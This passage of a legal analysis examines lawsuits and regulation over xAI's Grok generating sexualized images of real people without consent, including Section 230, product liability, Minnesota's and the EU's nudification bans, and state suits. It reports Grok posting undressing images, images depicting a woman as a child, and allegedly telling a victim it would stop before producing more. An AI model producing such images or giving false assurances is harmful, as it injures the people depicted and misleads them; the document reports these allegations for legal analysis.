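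Several plaintiffs say that Grok did this. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, a writer and the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on November 18. She alleges that users commented under her photograph asking for sexual images and that Grok posted them in reply, including some that removed her hijab (Bot Mutiny, *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). She also says that when she reported the images, X at first hid them only from her.

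Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and a company whose model drew a picture will struggle to show that it had no part in creating the picture. The company could argue that the model only carries out instructions, as photo-editing software does when it fills in a background. That argument gets weaker as the request gets shorter and the model supplies more of the result.

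The same disagreement has reached London, where Section 230 does not apply. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing the company in the High Court for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law over sexualized images of her. In its written defense, dated October 29, the company argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If the court agrees with her, that would mean the company chose part of the content, though not the subject.

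The company says it has removed images that broke its terms. It also argues that reasonable people would see the ones still online as fictitious and implausible, so Asato could not reasonably expect privacy in them. That argument would protect a human forger just as well, so it does not depend on who made the picture. It also does not fit every victim. The South Carolina woman feared that people would think she had taken the picture herself, and the picture had no label identifying it as AI-made.

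A company is not at fault merely because its model made an image. A human illustrator who accepted the same commission could be blamed, because they would know what the picture was for and could refuse. A model has no such knowledge, so any fault must lie in what people at the company decided, such as which requests the model would accept and how carefully they tested it before release. Making the picture does weaken the company's defense that it is only a host. It also lets the company prevent a fake by declining to produce it, whereas a host sees one only after somebody has made it.

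### What the plaintiffs say xAI chose

The South Carolina woman's proposed class action, filed in California on January 23, includes product liability and negligence claims. The plaintiffs allege that xAI abandoned industry-standard safeguards and did not do proper red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also point to Grok's published system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other rules applied.

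That wording helps the plaintiffs but does not prove their case. Adults may lawfully make sexual pictures of fictional people, and xAI's terms banned undressing real ones. xAI's difficulty is the gap between the ban its users had agreed to and the instruction, which made no matching exception. The image board had the same gap.

In March, three young people filed another class action after a man turned their photographs into abuse images. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing them, xAI marketed a "Spicy Mode" and instructed the model to presume good intentions even when a request suggested that the subject was young. The lawyers also allege that xAI licensed Grok to other companies' apps for money, and that the man used one such app to make the images.

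Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15 over sexual images of her, including some that depicted her as a child. She claims that Grok is a defective product for which xAI is strictly liable. Under New York law, she would have to show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury, and a jury would weigh the product's usefulness against its danger. She also alleges that Grok replied to her that it would stop, then produced many more images. If so, Grok had received a warning about the harm, but its reply does not prove that anyone at xAI knew.

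State officials have made similar complaints. In January, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter accusing the company itself, not only its users, of breaking state law. In a joint letter, state attorneys general noted that xAI had marketed Grok's permissiveness as a selling point, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026).

### Whether rewards or missing safeguards explain the abuse

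These complaints combine two kinds of claim. The first is that xAI gave people a reason to make the pictures, through attention and promotion, and profited when they did. The second is that it failed to stop them. The distinction matters to anyone who runs a reward scheme, because a company can fail to prevent abuse without having encouraged it.

Attention is the nearest thing to a reward in the dispute. A user who typed a request under a stranger's photograph got a public result that other people could see and copy. This visibility probably helped the trend spread, though Grok did not offer it as a prize and nobody has measured its effect. Attention on X cannot explain the worst cases. The stepfather's alleged victim was a child in a family photograph, and the man in the March lawsuit traded his images on other services.

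Musk's posts are the best evidence of promotion. His picture of himself in a bikini harmed nobody, but his picture of Gates came closer to the conduct the plaintiffs complain about. Under *Grokster*, the plaintiffs would need to show that the company meant to encourage undressing people without their consent, and *Cox* has since made it harder to infer that purpose from what a company knew. "Spicy Mode" advertises sexual content in general, most of which is lawful. The posts and the advertising make it harder for xAI to call the trend a surprise, but they are weaker proof that xAI intended it.

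The plaintiffs say that xAI exploited the victims again when it restricted the feature to paying subscribers instead of removing it. Unlike a bounty, a subscription is paid by the user to the company. It probably discourages some people, because it makes abuse more expensive and leaves a payment record that may help investigators. But it also gives xAI income from those who continue, much as the hypothetical image company keeps a tenth of each banned commission. Charging for access is therefore evidence about xAI's motives, not the users'. The plaintiffs have published no figures on how many people subscribed to make such pictures.

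The claim about safeguards has better support. xAI offered picture editing on X for a year before opening it to everyone, so if users were asking Grok to undress people during that year, the company had time to notice. It then imposed limits within about two weeks of the launch, so at least some limits were practical, though American courts may not treat a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness. The North Carolina Department of Justice reported that xAI's January measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images. Reuters' February test suggests that much of the remaining problem was in the requests Grok would accept, since the users in that test had said that nobody consented.

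The evidence on timing is less clear than it looks. The December launch removed the charge, made editing easier and coincided with a burst of attention, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The January limits came at the height of the scandal, and some users may have stopped because they feared arrest.

The stepfather's case shows how safeguards can matter even when a user needs no reward or encouragement to misuse a model. According to the lawsuit, he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models, which suggests that other companies' restrictions worked on him. A defender of xAI can argue that he was determined to make the images and would have found another tool. That may be right, given how many undressing apps exist.

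### Laws that bind the tool

American federal law has mostly treated the user as the wrongdoer and the platform as a host. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent, and requires platforms to remove them when asked. Minnesota's legislature went further, voting 197 to 1 for a law that bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part missing from the original photograph of an identifiable person. Under the law, which took effect on August 1, 2026, companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

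xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law is an overbroad restriction on free speech. It also says its image tool has rigorous protections against undressing real people. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports, arguing that Minnesota had gone much further than federal law and could stifle AI. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and another free-speech group thought some of the wording went too far, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*.

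Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law, on July 31 and September 4. He relied heavily on timing, because xAI waited almost three months after the law passed and then asked for emergency relief days before it took effect. In the September order, he also accepted the state's reason for regulating the tool, that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough". He left the free-speech question for later and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

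Despite those refusals, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Appeals courts normally consider a challenger's chance of success before granting such a pause, but this order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (2026).

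The European Union's ban took effect two months later, on December 2. The new text of the AI Act, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), forbids marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such material. A general-purpose model can therefore stay on sale if its safeguards are good enough, and victims do not need to show that the provider wanted the abuse.

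The ban covers the hypothetical image board if the company supplies the model. If the company only posts bounties and members use their own software, the ban would probably cover the members' use but might not cover the company or its fifty-dollar reward.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools may also miss the worst of them. A day after it began, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short a test, but Shavell's work on wrongdoers who cannot pay describes the same problem. A large fine threatens a company like xAI, which has a name, assets and investors, much more than an anonymous site that can reopen under another address.

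### The rulings that would settle it

In the American cases brought by victims, courts have so far mostly decided where the cases should be heard. In late September, the judge in the California class action refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. X's terms of service direct users to sue in Texas. xAI moved St. Clair's case to federal court and sued her in Texas for suing in New York. In July, a New York judge refused to delay the transfer to Texas of what appears to be her case while a petition was pending at the Second Circuit.

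A ruling on Section 230 in the California case would do the most to settle whether the law treats generating an image differently from hosting one. If the judge holds that a picture made by Grok is information from somebody else, xAI gets the same protection as a host, and victims will have to look mainly to users and to new legislation. If the judge holds that xAI helped create the picture, the case can go on to whether xAI was careless. In *Lemmon* the harm came from a car crash, so these plaintiffs need a court to extend that case's reasoning about product design, or adopt different reasoning, to cover harm done by the content itself.

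St. Clair's case could decide whether a chatbot counts as a product and whether the law requires safer defaults. Asato has asked an English court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. A judgment for her would show that an English court can order changes to a model's design to protect one victim, but it would not bind American courts.

Other cases could end without settling whether the maker or the user is responsible for what Grok produces. Baltimore has sued xAI under consumer protection law, and the case was still pending in July, when news reports last gave its status. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23. Virginia alleges that they misled people about Grok's safeguards and seeks up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*).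 A state can win such a claim by proving that a company misdescribed its product, without any court deciding whether the company or its user made the pictures. The Eighth Circuit's ruling will decide whether Minnesota may regulate the tool, and the Texas suit against the user can at most decide what he owes xAI.

A ruling would be most useful to operators of reward programs if it addressed the promotion claims separately from the safeguard claims. A verdict based only on missing filters would affect companies that supply models but have little bearing on a site that pays for pictures made elsewhere. If a court held xAI liable because it had publicized the trend and profited from it, the site's payments would be harder to defend, since offering cash for a picture is more clearly encouragement than reposting one.
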